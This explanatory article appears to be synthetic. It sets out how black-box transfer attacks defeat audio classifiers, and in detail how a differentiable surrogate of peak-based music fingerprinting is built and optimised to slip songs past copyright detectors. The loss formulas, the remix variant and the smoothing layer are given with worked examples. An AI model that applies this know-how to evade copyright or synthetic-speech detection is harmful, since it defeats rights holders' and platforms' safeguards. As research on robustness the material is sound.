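# Black-box transfer attacks on audio classifiers: differentiable surrogates and input smoothing

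## What can an attacker do who cannot see inside an audio system?

An audio classifier assigns a label to a recording, such as a genre, a speaker's name or a verdict that a voice is synthetic. Music fingerprint matchers, which look a recording up in a database and return either a known song or "no match", count as classifiers too. All of these systems are open to adversarial attacks, in which someone adds a calculated signal to a recording so that the classifier returns a wrong label while people still recognise what they hear.

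An attacker can most easily calculate how to alter a recording with access to the classifier's internals, which companies rarely publish. An outsider can instead build or download a model that does a similar job (the surrogate), use it to calculate the alteration, and submit the altered recording to the closed system (the target). Researchers call this a black-box transfer attack. In the best-known audio case, *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) imitated a published fingerprinting method and used the imitation to get altered songs past two commercial services.

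### Recordings, spectrograms and labels

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Wang (2003), in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*, tested the method behind the music-recognition service Shazam at 8,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample. At that rate, a 15-second clip is a list of 120,000 whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767. Many programs then rescale the samples to the range −1 to 1. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this step for speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*.

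The next stage is often a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency over time. The program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, usually of 20 milliseconds in speech systems according to Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on such systems. It then applies a Fourier transform to each frame. For a frame with samples s₀ to s_(N−1), the strength of frequency k is

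|Σ sₙ · e^(−2πikn/N)|

where the sum runs over the N samples of the frame. The result is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Every cell depends on every sample in its frame, so a small change to the samples makes a small change to the cells.

A neural classifier usually computes a probability for each possible label, but the service around it may return only the top one. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, a speech recogniser given the word "lock" assigns 90% to LOCK, 7% to LOOK and 3% to a misspelling. An attacker who sees these figures can tell when an altered recording lowers the probability of LOCK from 90% to 80%. If the service returns only the word, the attacker gets LOCK for both recordings and can't tell that the alteration had any effect.

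### Perturbations and their budget

An attacker adds a signal, called the perturbation δ, to the original recording x, so the classifier receives x + δ. The attacker has to keep δ small, because an unlimited δ could turn x into a different recording. The limit on the size of δ is the perturbation budget ε, which papers express in several ways.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single sample. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows a few large changes if the rest are small. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses limits of 30 for the ℓ∞ norm and 6,400 for the ℓ2 norm. If the samples are 16-bit whole numbers, as those sizes suggest, 30 is about a thousandth of full scale. Spread evenly over four seconds at 16,000 samples a second, an ℓ2 norm of 6,400 is a change of about 25 per sample,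 which is close to the ℓ∞ limit of 30.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the recording with the power of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Σx² / Σδ²)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the recording has a hundred times the power of the perturbation, and a higher ratio means a quieter perturbation relative to the recording. This ratio can vary widely under one ℓ∞ budget. Suppose the cap is 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the perturbation reaches it at every sample. The ratio is then 20 dB in a loud passage with a root-mean-square level of 0.1, but 0 dB in a quiet passage with a level of 0.01, where the perturbation is as strong as the music. The ℓ∞ figure also depends on the scale of the samples. Saadatpanah and colleagues rescale theirs to run from 0 to 1, which halves the figure that the same perturbation would have between −1 and 1.

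A targeted attack forces one chosen output, while an untargeted attack only has to cause an error. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that some targets may be easier to reach than others; for example, "lock" may be easier to turn into "clock" than into "open". For a classifier with only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Evading a copyright detector is mostly an untargeted problem, since the attacker only has to stop the detector from matching the audio to the right song.

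### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to compute a perturbation is projected gradient descent. It needs a loss L, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label y. In an untargeted attack the attacker wants that number to rise. Starting from the unaltered recording, the attacker repeats three steps:

1. Take the gradient. For every sample, compute how the loss would change if that sample rose slightly.
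2. Move the samples. Shift each one by a small step α, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Clip to the budget. Wherever the total change to a sample has gone beyond ε or −ε, cut it back to that limit.

In symbols, one round is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

where f is the model and ∇L is the gradient with respect to the samples. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, state the same rule for images and note that attackers generally set α to ε divided by the number of rounds. For a targeted attack, the attacker measures the loss against the chosen output and moves the samples so as to lower it.

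A simplified calculation shows why a coordinated perturbation changes the loss so much more than random noise. For small perturbations, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each sample's change times its gradient. If every sample moves by ε in the right direction, all the terms add up. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of the number of samples. For a clip of 120,000 samples with equal gradients, the coordinated perturbation would change the loss about 346 times as much as random noise of the same size. This figure is an idealisation, because real models are not linear and their gradients are not equal.

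The chain rule computes the gradient by multiplying the derivatives of all the stages between the samples and the loss, so each stage needs a useful derivative. The Fourier transform and the layers of a neural network have one. But the output of a stage that tests whether a cell is the highest in its neighbourhood, or whether a count exceeds a threshold, stays constant under small changes and then jumps. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, which gives the attacker no direction to move in. The search that picks a speech recogniser's final text poses a similar problem, and Abdullah and colleagues note that attackers have to find a differentiable substitute for it. Even an attacker with the complete source code of a fingerprint matcher would still have to replace its yes-or-no stages with smooth ones.

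### White-box access, queries and surrogates

An attacker with the model's parameters and gradients can mount a white-box attack, which takes some computing time but can be done without querying the running service. *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the need for this access impractical against commercial speech recognisers, whose architecture and parameters outsiders do not know. White-box results still help an operator by showing roughly how vulnerable the system would be if the model leaked.

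An attacker without the parameters can query the target and learn from its outputs. If the target returns scores, the attacker can change the recording slightly and estimate the slope from the change in score. Changing one sample at a time would take 120,000 queries for a single gradient of a 15-second clip, so practical methods change many samples at once in random directions, which gives only a rough estimate. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from a recording that already gets the desired label and gradually move it towards the original while keeping that label. Fang and colleagues, and Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, tabulated what earlier attacks of both kinds needed.

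| Attack | Target | What the target returns | Queries | Tabulated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | speech recogniser | scores | about 300,000 | Fang and colleagues |
| SGEA | speech recogniser | scores | about 100,000 | Fang and colleagues |
| Occam | speech recogniser | final text only | about 10,000 | Fang and colleagues |
| Devil's Whisper | speech recogniser | confidence score | about 1,500 | Fang and colleagues |
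| FakeBob | speaker recogniser | score | 10,000 or more | Hwang and colleagues |
| SirenAttack | speaker recogniser | score | 7,500 or more | Hwang and colleagues |

The attacks had different goals, so their query counts show only orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank them. Money is probably the smaller obstacle for an attacker. Cheng and colleagues cite a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's speech service, or 0.4 cents each. At that rate, a 1,500-query attack would cost around $6. They also point out that a burst of near-identical recordings may set off intrusion detection, and that a finished perturbation can stop working when the provider updates the model, a risk that transfer attacks share.

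Some attacks need far fewer queries. Hwang and colleagues reached success rates of up to 91.65% with 50 queries, and Cheng and colleagues needed 35 on average. Both methods generate new speech instead of perturbing an existing recording, so they don't help an attacker who wants to preserve a particular song. Counting changed labels can also overstate an attack's practical success. *MixedTruth* (2026) found that it did so substantially in a test of a label-only attack on a detector of synthetic speech and backgrounds, with 2,000 recordings and between 100 and 5,000 queries.

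In a fairly direct comparison on music, attacks with query access were only modestly less effective than attacks with white-box access. *MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacked one model that identifies cover songs and another that identifies genres. White-box projected gradient descent, with at most 10 rounds, succeeded on 82% of recordings against the first model and 85% against the second. Two standard query methods, with up to 1,000 queries each, succeeded on 66% to 75%, and listeners rated the recordings they produced as slightly more altered.

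In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model without querying the target. The surrogate must resemble the target in the ways that affect transfer, and the attacker has to guess what those are from published papers, open-source code or the provider's documentation. A perturbation may defeat the surrogate completely and have no effect on the target, and the attacker can find this out only by submitting the file. Because the attacker sends no trial recordings, the target's operator has no trail of them to notice. The attack is also possible when the attacker never sees any output, as with the telephone surveillance system that Abdullah and colleagues use as their example of the most restrictive case.

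### How peak-based music fingerprinting works

Wang's detailed description of Shazam's algorithm gives attackers a good starting point for guessing how a music system works. The program computes a spectrogram and keeps only its peaks, the points with more energy than all their neighbours. It chooses peaks spread fairly evenly over time, prefers the strongest in each area, and then discards their loudness. The result is a sparse map of dots that Wang likens to a star field.

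A single dot is little help in identifying a song, since a frequency axis with 1,024 steps carries only 10 bits of information. The program therefore pairs each dot with several nearby dots. Each pair gives two frequencies and the time between the dots, which together form a compact number of about 30 bits called a hash. Wang estimates that with ten partners for every dot, the database takes roughly ten times the storage and a search runs about 10,000 times faster.

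To identify a clip, the program looks up each of the clip's hashes and, for every match, subtracts the hash's time in the clip from its time in the song. Chance matches give scattered differences, but if the clip comes from the song, many matches share one difference, which is the point in the song where the clip begins. The score is the number of matches that share this difference. Wang uses the scores of wrong songs to set a threshold that keeps false matches to a rate the application can tolerate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%.

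Saadatpanah and colleagues take three properties of a good fingerprint from this design:

- It is localised in time. Each hash depends only on a short stretch of audio, so a fragment of a song is enough.
- It is unaffected by shifts in time. The same passage yields nearly the same hashes wherever the clip starts or ends.
- It is robust. A degraded copy still yields many of the hashes of the clean original.

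Wang adds that hashes must be distinctive enough to keep chance matches rare. In his tests, with pub noise mixed into 15-second clips and a database of 10,000 tracks, recognition fell to 50% only at about −9 dB, where the noise has eight times the power of the music. A match can survive on 1% to 2% of the hashes, so an attacker may have to destroy nearly all of them. The pairing of peaks makes this easier, because a hash disappears when either of its two peaks moves. If peaks survive independently of one another, moving 90% of them leaves about 1% of the hashes.

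A system that is robust to noise may not be robust to other changes. The program audfprint grew out of open code that Ellis published in *Robust Landmark-Based Audio Fingerprinting*, which built on Wang's ideas. Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues (2026) found in *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* that audfprint identified 91% of speech recordings after a time shift but about 0.1% after a pitch shift of half a semitone, which moves every peak to a new frequency. Newer methods train a neural network to turn each segment into a vector and search for the nearest vectors in the database. One of them, GraFPrint, still identified about 98% of the pitch-shifted recordings. A commercial matcher may use either approach, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

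### Why copyright detectors might be exposed

Saadatpanah and colleagues also give three reasons to expect copyright detectors to be especially vulnerable. They base these reasons on the nature of the task and do not measure any of them separately.

Attackers have an advantage when users upload files directly to the detector. A perturbation aimed at a smart speaker has to survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, but an uploaded file skips all three. Abdullah and colleagues likewise rank direct file input as the easiest medium for an attacker. They add that MP3 compression discards part of a perturbation, so the advantage shrinks if the file undergoes lossy compression before it reaches the detector.

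Another argument starts from the fact that most uploads match nothing in the database. A phone app that names songs can guess harmlessly when it is unsure, but a copyright detector that guesses will block lawful uploads. Its operator therefore has to set a conservative threshold, and the attacker only has to push the score below it. Research on content registries supports the need for a strict threshold. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) puts the false-match rate that a service with millions of works needs at one in ten million comparisons or lower. Even at one in ten million, comparing an upload with ten million works would produce one false match on average. It is less certain that a strict threshold makes evasion easy. If 1% of the hashes can establish a match, the threshold may still be far below the score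 of a clean copy, and only the operator knows how far.

The remaining argument is that different works share features. Saadatpanah and colleagues compare this to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with many similar breeds of dog, where a small change to a picture moves it into a neighbouring class. The analogy fits peak-based matching poorly, since Wang reports that the algorithm can identify the right performance among several that listeners can hardly tell apart. It fits neural fingerprints better. When Altwlkany and colleagues shifted the pitch of speech recordings by a semitone, 29.7% of one neural method's wrong matches still belonged to the right speaker. With 110 speakers in the collection, chance would give about 1%.

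## How is a closed fingerprinting system rebuilt so that gradients can attack it?

An attacker who has the trained network of a neural fingerprinting system can run projected gradient descent on it directly. Hand-designed features, such as the spectrogram peaks in Wang's algorithm, need preparation first. Saadatpanah and colleagues argue that an attacker can often rewrite a hand-designed method as a shallow neural network and attack it in the same way. Their own surrogate, built in TensorFlow, is a simplified version of Shazam's method.

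*Attacks on copyright systems*, a University of Maryland project page, explains that Shazam was chosen because its fingerprinting method is one of the few published ones known to have been used in industry. It was also meant to be a harder test than an ordinary neural network, which is easy to attack.

A later experiment on images suggests that hand-designed features are harder to attack, though not by much. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried to hide 100 registered pictures from several image matchers. With changes of at most 2 grey levels per pixel, they hid every picture from every trained network they attacked this way. For the hand-designed matchers, they first had to build differentiable surrogates. With the same limit, they hid 22% of the pictures from PDQ, an image fingerprint made by Meta, and 74% and 81% from two others. At 8 grey levels, the figure for PDQ rose to 97%. They scored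 the attacks on the real fingerprinting programs, so the surrogates were close enough to the originals for the attacks to transfer.

### From samples to a spectrogram

The first layer of Saadatpanah and colleagues' surrogate smooths the recording with a short averaging filter, which they added to help perturbations transfer. The next layer computes the spectrogram by convolution, the basic operation of many neural networks. It slides a short list of weights, called a kernel, along the recording. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the samples beneath them and adds up the products.

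For a spectrogram, the kernel for frequency k is the wave e^(−2πikn/N) from the Fourier transform, where N is the number of samples in a frame. It combines a cosine and a sine, so a program can use two ordinary kernels for each frequency. If the cosine kernel gives a and the sine kernel gives b, the strength of the frequency is

φ = √(a² + b²)

For example, suppose a frame contains the four samples 1, 0, −1, 0, which form one full cycle of a wave. For k = 1, the cosine kernel is also 1, 0, −1, 0, so a = 2. The sine kernel is 0, 1, 0, −1, so b = 0 and φ = 2. If the wave starts one sample later, the samples are 0, 1, 0, −1. Then a = 0 and b = 2, but φ is still 2, because the magnitude does not depend on where in its cycle the wave begins.

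The same frame shows why gradients can pass through this layer. Raising the first sample from 1 to 1.1 raises φ from 2 to 2.1 at k = 1 and from 0 to 0.1 at k = 0. The chain rule can therefore be applied backwards from any cell to the samples that produced it.

*nnAudio* (Cheuk, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) describes the same construction in a software library that computes spectrograms on graphics processors. The stride, which is the distance the kernel moves between positions, sets how much the frames overlap. A stride of N puts them end to end, and a stride of N/2 makes each frame overlap the next by half. Cheuk and colleagues wanted the kernels to be trainable so that a network could learn a spectrogram suited to its task. An attacker keeps the kernels fixed and propagates the gradient back through them to the audio samples.

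The surrogate has no learned weights because a formula defines every kernel, so building it requires neither training data nor queries to the target. Convolution also keeps the fingerprint localised in time. Because the same kernels apply everywhere, a delayed passage produces nearly the same cells at a later time, and exactly the same cells if the delay is a whole number of strides.

### From a spectrogram to a map of peaks

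The full spectrogram φ makes a poor fingerprint because it is bulky to store and slight noise changes it. Like Wang, Saadatpanah and colleagues keep only the peaks. They find these by max pooling, a standard network layer that replaces each cell with the highest value in a window around it. A cell is a peak if its value in φ equals its pooled value. The fingerprint ψ is a map with 1 at every peak and 0 elsewhere.

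Take a single row of seven cells with the strengths

[1, 1, 2, 5, 2, 1, 1]

and a window that reaches three cells to either side. Every window contains the 5, so max pooling turns the row into seven fives. Only the fourth cell equals its pooled value, so ψ is [0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0]. On a real spectrogram the window is a rectangle that covers both time and frequency.

AudioLabs' *Audio Identification*, a teaching notebook, finds peaks with the same test but also requires a minimum strength. Without that minimum, every cell in a silent passage would count as a peak, because all the cells are zero and each one equals the maximum of its neighbourhood. The formula in the attack has no such minimum. The notebook also shows that a larger window yields fewer peaks, so the designer can adjust the window size to set how dense the map is.

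The surrogate computes the map but leaves out the hashing and matching that follow in Wang's algorithm, so it has no database and doesn't identify songs. Saadatpanah and colleagues assume that if a recording's peaks move far enough, the target's later stages will fail.

Like any yes-or-no stage, the map provides no useful gradient. If the 5 in the example rises to 5.1 or falls to 2.1, ψ stays the same. If it falls below 2, ψ changes abruptly because the cells on either side are now higher.

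Researchers who train networks with hard thresholds often avoid this problem by using the straight-through estimator. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) describes this method, which applies the threshold when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is biased, and its sign is guaranteed to be right only for a single layer. *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems* (2020) includes a variant that uses the slope of a smooth curve with a similar shape. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used the same idea to attack defences that relied on blocking gradients. An attacker could treat the peak test in this way, but Saadatpanah and colleagues instead put the strengths φ back into the loss.

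### The overlap loss

The attacker needs a number that measures how similar two fingerprints are. The simplest is the count of peaks that they share, |ψ(x)·ψ(y)|, where x is the altered recording and y is the original (not a label, as it was in projected gradient descent). This count has the same flat stretches and jumps as the maps. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore multiply each shared peak by its strength:

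J(x, y) = |φ(x)·ψ(x)·ψ(y)|

The loss is the total strength of the shared peaks. The two maps select which cells count, and the gradient comes from φ. In the example row, the altered recording starts identical to the original, so the loss is 5. Lowering the peak to 3 reduces the loss to 3. Once the peak drops below its neighbours, ψ(x) becomes zero at that cell and the loss falls to zero.

This loss works very well when the attacker has the exact system, but Saadatpanah and colleagues call the resulting perturbations brittle and report that they transfer poorly. Suppose the attack changes the row to

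[1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 2, 1]

The peak has moved from the fourth cell to the fifth. The two maps now share no peak, so the loss and its gradient are both zero, and the attack stops moving the peak.

Moving a peak by one cell in the surrogate may have little effect on a real matcher. The examples in the AudioLabs notebook use frames of 2,048 samples at 22,050 samples a second and start a new frame every 1,024 samples, so one cell covers about 11 Hz and 46 milliseconds. If the target uses frames half as long, each of its cells covers twice the frequency range. A peak that moves up or down one cell in the surrogate then moves only half a cell in the target and may stay in the same cell.

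Matchers can also be designed to tolerate small shifts in peak position. AudioLabs found that noise and lossy coding sometimes move peaks slightly, and its matching function can accept a peak that lies a cell or more from its expected position. With a tolerance of one cell, the altered row above still matches the original.

Wang's hashes also tolerate some time shifts, because a hash does not record when its two peaks occur. If both peaks move one frame later, the hash stays the same, even though the overlap loss counts both as gone. A small perturbation budget makes it unlikely that a whole song will shift this way, but two neighbouring peaks could still move together.

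### The neighbourhood loss

To make perturbations transfer better, Saadatpanah and colleagues wrote a loss that stays positive until the area around each original peak is clear. It compares two windows centred on the original peak's position. The wide window reaches w₁ cells in each direction, as in the peak test, and the narrow window reaches only w₂ cells. If the highest cell in the wide window is clearly higher than every cell in the narrow one, the strongest cell in the area has moved away from the original peak.

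The loss adds up one term for every peak in the original:

J(x, y) = Σᵢ ReLU(c − (max over |j| ≤ w₁ of φ(i+j; x) − max over |j| ≤ w₂ of φ(i+j; x))) · ψ(i; y)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The margin c is the amount by which the wide maximum must exceed the narrow one for the term to become zero. The factor ψ(i; y) limits the sum to cells that were peaks in the original.

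Let w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1 and c = 1. The only original peak is in the fourth cell, so the wide window covers all seven cells and the narrow one covers cells three to five. Before the attack, the highest cell in both windows is the 5. The difference is 0 and the loss is 1. After the one-cell move, the 5 is in the fifth cell, which is still inside the narrow window, so the loss remains 1. It reaches zero if the attack moves the peak two cells:

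[1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 2]

Now the wide maximum is 5 and the narrow maximum is 3. The difference of 2 exceeds the margin.

| Row | Position of the peak | Overlap loss | Neighbourhood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 5, 2, 1, 1 | cell 4 (original) | 5 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 2, 1 | cell 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 2 | cell 6 | 0 | 0 |

The width w₂ therefore sets how far a peak has to move, and c sets how much higher the new peak has to be. With c = 3, the last row would still have a loss of 1. A larger margin guards against small differences between the two systems' spectrograms, which could erase a small one. Increasing either setting requires bigger changes to the spectrogram, which usually means a stronger perturbation.

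Saadatpanah and colleagues state that no peak can remain within w₂ cells once the wide maximum exceeds the narrow one. That is nearly true, but there is an exception at the edge of the wide window. Consider

[6, 1, 2, 4, 5, 2, 1]

The wide maximum is 6 and the narrow maximum is 5, so the loss is zero. Yet the fifth cell is still a peak under the surrogate's test, because the 6 is four cells away, outside its window. The old peak has moved only one cell. Like the overlap loss, this loss also fails to account for pairs of peaks that move together in time.

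### The smoothed maximum

With exact maxima, the neighbourhood loss has no slope at the start of the attack. The old peak is then the highest cell in both the wide and the narrow window, so raising or lowering it changes both maxima equally and their difference stays at zero. In the example, the loss stays at 1 whether the peak is 4.9, 5 or 5.1.

Saadatpanah and colleagues make the loss differentiable by replacing each maximum with a smoothed one:

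S_α(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ xᵢ·e^(αxᵢ) / Σ e^(αxᵢ)

This is a weighted average in which higher values get exponentially larger weights. The parameter α, unrelated to the step size in projected gradient descent, controls how strongly the average favors higher values. At α = 0, the weights are equal and the result is the ordinary mean. As α grows, the result approaches the maximum.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at α = 1, the weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the smoothed maximum is about 2.58. At α = 5, the smoothed maximum is about 2.99. For 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at α = 1, the weights are nearly equal and the smoothed maximum is about 0.21, close to the mean of 0.2. Dividing all the values by ten has the same effect on the weights as dividing α by ten.

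The scale of the spectrogram therefore matters as much as α, which Saadatpanah and colleagues set to 1 in all their experiments for simplicity. Their Fourier formula adds up the samples in a frame without dividing by the frame's length, so a pure tone with an amplitude of 0.1 has a strength of about 51 in a frame of 1,024 samples. At that scale, a peak a few units above its neighbours gets almost all the weight. If a program divided by the frame length, the same tone would have a strength of about 0.05, and the smoothed maximum would be close to a mean.

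On the three example rows, the smoothed neighbourhood loss at α = 1 is 1.23 for the original, 1.22 after the one-cell move and 0 after the two-cell move. It keeps the order of the exact version and adds a slight slope between the first two. The original scores above the margin of 1 because the low cells in the wide window pull its average down, giving it a smoothed maximum of 4.50, compared with 4.73 for the narrow window. An exact maximum could never be lower over the wide window than over the narrow one.

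The slope of the smoothed loss can sometimes point the wrong way for the attack. If the peak in the original row rises from 5 to 6, the loss falls from 1.23 to 1.12, although the peak hasn't moved. Gradient descent on this row alone would therefore begin by strengthening the peak. If all seven values are a tenth as large, the slope reverses. Cutting the peak from 0.5 to 0.4 then lowers the loss from about 1.11 to 1.09, which is what the attacker wants. So a closer approximation to the true maximum can give the attack a less useful gradient. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know the scale of the spectrogram as well as α.

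### Finding the perturbation

With the smoothed neighbourhood loss as J, the attacker solves

minimise J(x + δ, x) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original song, which also serves as the reference. The loss measures similarity, so the attacker lowers it, whereas the usual untargeted attack raises its loss. The program has to compute the binary map only for the unaltered song and can treat it as a constant, so no yes-or-no stage remains between the perturbation and the loss.

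In each round, the program passes x + δ through the smoothing and Fourier layers, compares the two windows around every original peak, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every sample. It then updates δ with the Adam optimiser (Kingma and Ba, 2014). Basic projected gradient descent uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every sample by the same amount. Adam sets each sample's step size from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient, so a sample whose gradient keeps the same sign moves further than one whose gradient keeps changing sign.

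After the Adam step, the program clips δ to the budget. Only this cap keeps the altered song close to the original, and it doesn't account for which changes people can hear. Saadatpanah and colleagues expect that better tools could make the perturbations less noticeable.

### The remix variant

The default attack removes identifiable frequencies from the song, which can sound unnatural. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore designed a second version, the "remix", that also pulls the fingerprint towards that of another song. It uses the neighbourhood loss with the two windows swapped:

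J_remix(x, y) = Σᵢ ReLU(c − (max over |j| ≤ w₂ of φ(i+j; x) − max over |j| ≤ w₁ of φ(i+j; x))) · ψ(i; y)

where y is now the other song. The term for each of its peaks is lowest when the strongest cell in the area lies close to that peak. Suppose the other song has a peak in the fourth cell. The row [1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 2] has a narrow maximum of 3 and a wide maximum of 5, so its remix loss is 1 − (3 − 5) = 3. The row [1, 1, 2, 5, 2, 1, 1], with its peak in the right place, has a loss of 1. With exact maxima the loss can't go any lower, because the narrow maximum never exceeds the wide one. That floor is harmless, since adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient.

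The full problem combines both aims:

minimise J(x + δ, x) + λ·J_remix(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The number λ sets how much weight the other song gets, and p stands for whichever norm measures the budget.

The remix should sound more natural because of a property that Wang called approximate linear superposability. When two songs play together, many of each song's peaks survive in the mixture, since a strong frequency in one song often falls where the other is quiet. A perturbation that creates the other song's peaks will therefore tend to resemble that song, and the listener hears something closer to two pieces of music at once than to noise. Having to create those peaks may require a larger perturbation. Saadatpanah and colleagues offer sample recordings in support but report no listening test.

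Mixing in another song would not be enough to hide the original. Wang found that Shazam's algorithm could identify each of several tracks in a mixture, even with a large database. The remix attack therefore still needs the first term of the problem, which drives the original song's peaks away.

### How far the surrogate may be from a commercial system

Saadatpanah and colleagues say that none of them is an expert in audio processing or fingerprinting and that their implementation is far from optimal. In the version they presented at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, they still call their surrogates "fairly rudimentary" because these use hand-crafted features, while commercial systems probably use trained neural networks. On the University of Maryland project page, they say this likely mismatch is why attacks on commercial services need larger perturbations than attacks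 on the surrogate.

Their guess about commercial systems was reasonable at the time. *Now Playing* (Agüera y Arcas, Gfeller and colleagues, 2017) had already described a neural fingerprinter that Google put on its Pixel 2 phones. It turns each second of music into a list of 96 numbers. During training, the network learns to give similar lists to clean and noisy copies of the same moment in a song, and different lists to everything else. An engineer doesn't have to decide that peaks are what matters. According to *Pied Piper* (2022), a paper on music search, Google's Sound Search later extended the feature to more than 100 million songs.

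Both are music-recognition services, and the evidence about copyright detectors is weaker. An undated article in Analytics India Magazine reports that YouTube's Content ID runs on a deep-learning system from Google Brain. The article also credits the music matching to a finite-state transducer, a sequence-matching method that isn't a neural network. Peak-based matching also remains in successful commercial use, according to AudioLabs.

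More recent comparisons show why a company might prefer a trained network. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, altered ten-second clips in eleven ways and looked for them among 5,000 tracks. Their best network identified 88% of the clips, against 49% for an open-source program similar to Shazam. The gap was especially wide when they changed the speed of the music (96% against 25%). Kazempourradi and colleagues found a smaller difference, with a neural fingerprint detecting 86% of altered recordings and the peak-based program audfprint detecting 66%. They caution that the neural method may have been trained on some of the test music.

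The mismatch can stop an attack from transferring. Kazempourradi and colleagues also computed perturbations for 60 tracks on CLAP, a neural network that describes the content of a recording, and all of them fooled it. They then tested the altered tracks on fingerprinting programs with hand-designed features. Chromaprint, which is open source, still matched all 60. Another program, audfprint, missed 12% at the loudest setting, where the perturbation was acting as ordinary noise, and none at the quietest. The result may not carry over to Saadatpanah and colleagues' attack, because this experiment went from a trained network to hand-designed features, while theirs probably went the other way, and because CLAP isn't built to recognise particular recordings.

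## What does the smoothing layer do to the perturbation?

The surrogate's first layer replaces each sample of the recording with a weighted average of its neighbours. Saadatpanah and colleagues take the weights from a normalised Hann kernel, a single smooth hump:

h(n) = sin²(πn/N) / Σ sin²(πi/N)

Here N is the width of the kernel, and both n and the sum run from 0 to N. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1, so a constant signal passes through unchanged. With N = 4, the weights are 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. The kernel is named after Julius von Hann, an Austrian meteorologist who smoothed climate data with this three-point average.

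The smoothing layer slides the Hann shape along the whole recording as a filter, which weakens the high frequencies. Audio programs more often use the shape as a window, multiplying each frame by it before the Fourier transform so that the frame fades in and out.

### Why the surrogate has this layer

One of the two main reasons Saadatpanah and colleagues give for the smoothing layer is that it removes discontinuities that optimisation can introduce into the waveform. The attack adjusts every sample separately, so one sample can rise by ε while the next falls by ε. A click one sample long contains all frequencies equally, so it affects every row of the spectrogram. With N = 8, the filter turns a click of height 1 into a hump of height 0.25 that lasts seven samples, and a sudden step into a ramp that takes seven samples to reach the top.

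The other reason is that the filter blocks perturbations that would not transfer well to other models. Saadatpanah and colleagues don't say which frequencies those perturbations occupy, but high ones are a plausible guess. A matcher that converts uploads to 8,000 samples a second, the rate in Wang's tests, removes any perturbation above 4,000 Hz before matching starts, because that rate cannot represent it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly argues that, for images, the target can cancel much of a perturbation that relies on pixels the target smooths or ignores.

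Saadatpanah and colleagues also write that the layer makes their surrogate "difficult to attack". This can help the attacker, because a perturbation that defeats a more resistant surrogate may depend less on features specific to that surrogate.

### Which frequencies the filter removes

The identity sin²t = (1 − cos 2t)/2 makes the kernel easier to analyse. The sum in the denominator equals N/2, so the weights become

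h(n) = (1 − cos(2πn/N)) / N

This is a plain average minus one cycle of a cosine. Suppose the recording has f samples a second and contains a tone at k·f/N hertz, which completes exactly k cycles in N samples. The filter multiplies the tone's amplitude by the absolute value of

H(k) = Σ h(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

where n runs from 0 to N − 1, since the last weight is zero. The plain average contributes only at k = 0, because the highs and lows of any whole number of cycles cancel. The cosine contributes only when the tone has the same frequency as the cosine, at k = 1, and its contribution there has size 1/2. The filter therefore halves a tone at f/N and removes a tone at 2f/N. It also removes tones at 3f/N, 4f/N and so on, up to half the sampling rate.

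The smoothing layer does not completely remove tones between these multiples. DSPRelated's *Generalized Hamming Window Family*, a chapter from a signal-processing textbook, gives the strongest remaining response beyond 2f/N as 31.5 dB below the response at zero frequency, or just under 3% of the amplitude. For a plain average of the same width, the strongest remaining response beyond its first zero is only 13 dB down, or about 22%.

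The table shows this for N = 8 at 8,000 samples per second. These numbers are only an illustration because Saadatpanah and colleagues do not state the width they used.

| Frequency of the tone | Amplitude left by the Hann kernel | Amplitude left by a plain average of 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 85% | 64% |
| 1,000 Hz | 50% | 0 |
| 1,500 Hz | 17% | 23% |
| 2,000 Hz | 0 | 0 |
| 2,500 Hz | 2% | 15% |
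| 3,000 Hz | 0 | 0 |
| 3,500 Hz | 0.4% | 13% |
| 4,000 Hz | 0 | 0 |

The frequencies scale with the sampling rate. At 44,100 samples a second, the same kernel would halve a tone at about 5,500 Hz and remove one at about 11,000 Hz.

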